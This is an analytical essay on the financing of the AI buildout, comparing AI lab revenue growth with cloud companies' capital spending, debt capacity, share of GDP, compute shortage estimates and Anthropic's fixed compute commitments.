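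Adding up companies' AI sales overstates the total. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for chips, the same dollar can appear in both companies' revenue. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and some of that was rent from AI labs. Exponential View's estimate avoids this by counting each sale once.

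The best reply to Cahn is that revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026, a 50-fold increase. Cahn's gap grew 7.5-fold over a slightly longer period. You and Bye caution that the two labs' growth may already be slowing, since their combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 but then took about four months to double again. So the revenue argument doesn't show that the cloud companies have reached a limit, only that they are making a very large bet, which pays off if AI revenue keeps at least doubling for several years.

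### Capital spending against the cloud companies' cash

The cloud companies used to pay for their data centers with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that this operating cash flow was growing 23 percent a year, while cash capital spending was growing 70 percent. It projected that the five companies' spending would exceed their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

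At some companies, capital spending overtook operating cash flow earlier than the trend projected. The trend put the crossing in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of that year for Meta, but both had negative *free cash flow* (operating cash flow minus capital spending) in the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon. Alphabet's figure, minus $9.1 billion, also reflected a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell 70 percent to $62 billion over the past twelve months.

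A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because profit deducts capital spending gradually, as depreciation. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis. Free cash flow also leaves out future payments the companies have committed to. By FactSet's count, they had signed about $820 billion of lease-related commitments, mostly for data centers, that did not yet count as debts on their balance sheets.

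How much they will need to borrow depends on which spending forecast is right. The table assumes that cash flow and spending are both $770 billion in 2026 and that cash flow keeps growing 23 percent a year.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Shortfall if spending grows 70% a year | Shortfall on the analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.95 trillion | $0.36 trillion | $0.15 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.16 trillion | $1.06 trillion | $0.04 trillion |
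| 2029 | $1.43 trillion | $2.35 trillion | None |

The companies' total debt was about $700 billion in mid-2026. If they borrowed the whole shortfall on the 70 percent path, they would owe about $2.1 trillion by the end of 2028, or 1.8 times a year's cash flow. FactSet says rating agencies typically downgrade companies like these when debt minus cash reaches 1.0 to 1.5 times yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The two ratios are not quite the same, but the comparison suggests borrowing would become noticeably harder around 2028. On the consensus path, debt would stay below a year's cash flow.

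A company can still borrow after a downgrade, but borrowing becomes more expensive. In July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's rating to one notch above speculative grade, and Oracle still planned to raise about $40 billion in its current financial year. The other four companies had debts of about one year's earnings or less. They can also sell shares, as Alphabet did in June, when it arranged to raise $84.75 billion. Investors may not always welcome this. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after it reported its third-quarter results, even though it had $82 billion in cash and securities. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, concludes that the boom now depends on whether investors and lenders are willing to fund it.

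Lenders are also financing data centers that never appear in the cloud companies' capital spending. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for data centers and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic had announced the project when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Of the $34.5 billion that paid for chips, investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest part that Broadcom guaranteed. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the labs' growth.

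That is a good reply for the next year or two. But Broadcom and Google guaranteed most of the debt and also profit from selling or renting out the chips, so a fall in demand would hurt them twice. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would take up to $690 billion at the cost of the first deal. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Financing the AI Buildout* that such deals move the risk without removing it. They leave the data centers heavily in debt, even when the cloud company that rents them looks financially sound.

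### Capital spending against GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh also estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2032, at about $41 billion a gigawatt, and will have started work on more. Investment would total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. That is a larger share than the country spent at the height of its canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms.

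Comparisons of AI spending with GDP often divide spending in one place by output in another. Epoch AI's $1 trillion figure for AI capital spending equals about 3 percent of American output, but part of the money pays for data centers abroad. Van Nieuwerburgh avoids this problem by counting only American projects. But that estimate also covers power infrastructure and sites owned by independent developers, so it is not comparable with the cloud companies' capital spending. If developers completed only half of the projects, the estimate's average would fall to about 1.8 percent of GDP.

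The railroad comparison is weak evidence for a ceiling, since no law of economics stops a country from investing more in AI than it once did in railroads. But the comparison is too favorable to AI in one respect, because railroads lasted for decades, while chips last only about five or six years. Owners therefore have to keep spending to maintain their computing capacity.

There is little evidence so far for the optimists' reply that AI will speed up economic growth enough to keep even very high spending affordable. The St. Louis Fed estimated that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 percent of the total. But that growth came from the investment itself, and this direct contribution falls to roughly zero once spending levels off, even at $1 trillion a year. AI would then have to raise growth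 by making people and companies more productive.

### When customers wanted more than the chips could serve

For much of 2026, the AI industry seemed to have more than enough demand. In March, S&P Global (2026) reported that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. In April, Axios reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Even in October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it.

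Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure the shortage. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla calculated how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate text with the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They corrected the calculation using 111 real tests of a closely related model. The estimated speed depended heavily on how much text each request contained, because long requests use more of a chip's memory and time.

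They estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper end assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as much as the heaviest users at large technology companies do. They estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. The table shows when demand would overtake supply, based on their figures.

| Request length (input and output tokens) | Supply per second, end of 2025 | Time until demand exceeds it, high estimate | Low estimate |
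|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 18 months | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | Already short | 10 months |

The range is too wide to show when a general shortage would begin, but the estimate suggests that capacity for long requests, which coding agents often make, would run short first. This fits Anthropic's experience. Supply may be growing faster than Emberson and Sevilla assumed. In November, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for this kind of agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

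A shortage is good evidence that customers want the data centers cloud companies are building, but weaker evidence about whether they will pay enough to cover the cost. Tokens served grew about tenfold a year, but revenue grew more slowly because prices fell and some of the growth came from cheap, small models. The rise in chip rents, about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, is stronger evidence because it shows that buyers would pay more for the same chip.

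By late November the shortage had given way to a glut, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, in which brokers described startups that had rented too much and were quietly looking for tenants. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 after Anthropic gave some chips back. Part of the extra supply may come from new limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips in Southeast Asia, which would free capacity without any fall in demand elsewhere. A few weeks of lower rents don't show that demand has weakened for good, but they do show that a shortage can end quickly.

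### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

A downturn would be dangerous for the labs because they commit to buying computing years ahead but have little guaranteed revenue from customers. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

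Anthropic's plans depend heavily on revenue growth. It owes minimum payments of $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, these payments would use up all of its revenue and leave nothing for salaries.

Anthropic could keep operating for about two and a half years if its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, its other expenses stayed at about $23 billion a year (the third-quarter rate without the charge for donated shares), and it canceled nothing and raised no new money. It would lose about $26 billion in the first year. From October 2027 its commitments average about $117 billion a year, so the yearly loss would grow to about $72 billion. The $131 billion of cash it reported in its filing would run out in spring 2029. Anthropic could delay that date by using the cancellation clauses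 in some of its contracts, such as those with SpaceX.

Amodei has described the same danger at a larger scale. *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes a February 2026 interview in which Amodei imagines buying enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earning only $800 billion. In that case, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Revenue that fell a fifth short of the forecast, or reached it a year late, would be enough to cause bankruptcy.

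Cloud companies have also made spending commitments. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Some of that is presumably for chips that Anthropic has agreed to rent, so adding Google's commitments to Anthropic's would count those chips twice. But if Anthropic stopped paying, Google would still owe its suppliers.

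The chips would still be usable after such a failure, but their owners would have to find new customers, probably at lower prices, and would order fewer chips the following year. The surviving labs could then rent more computing for the same money, so their training runs could keep growing for a time after capital spending began to fall.
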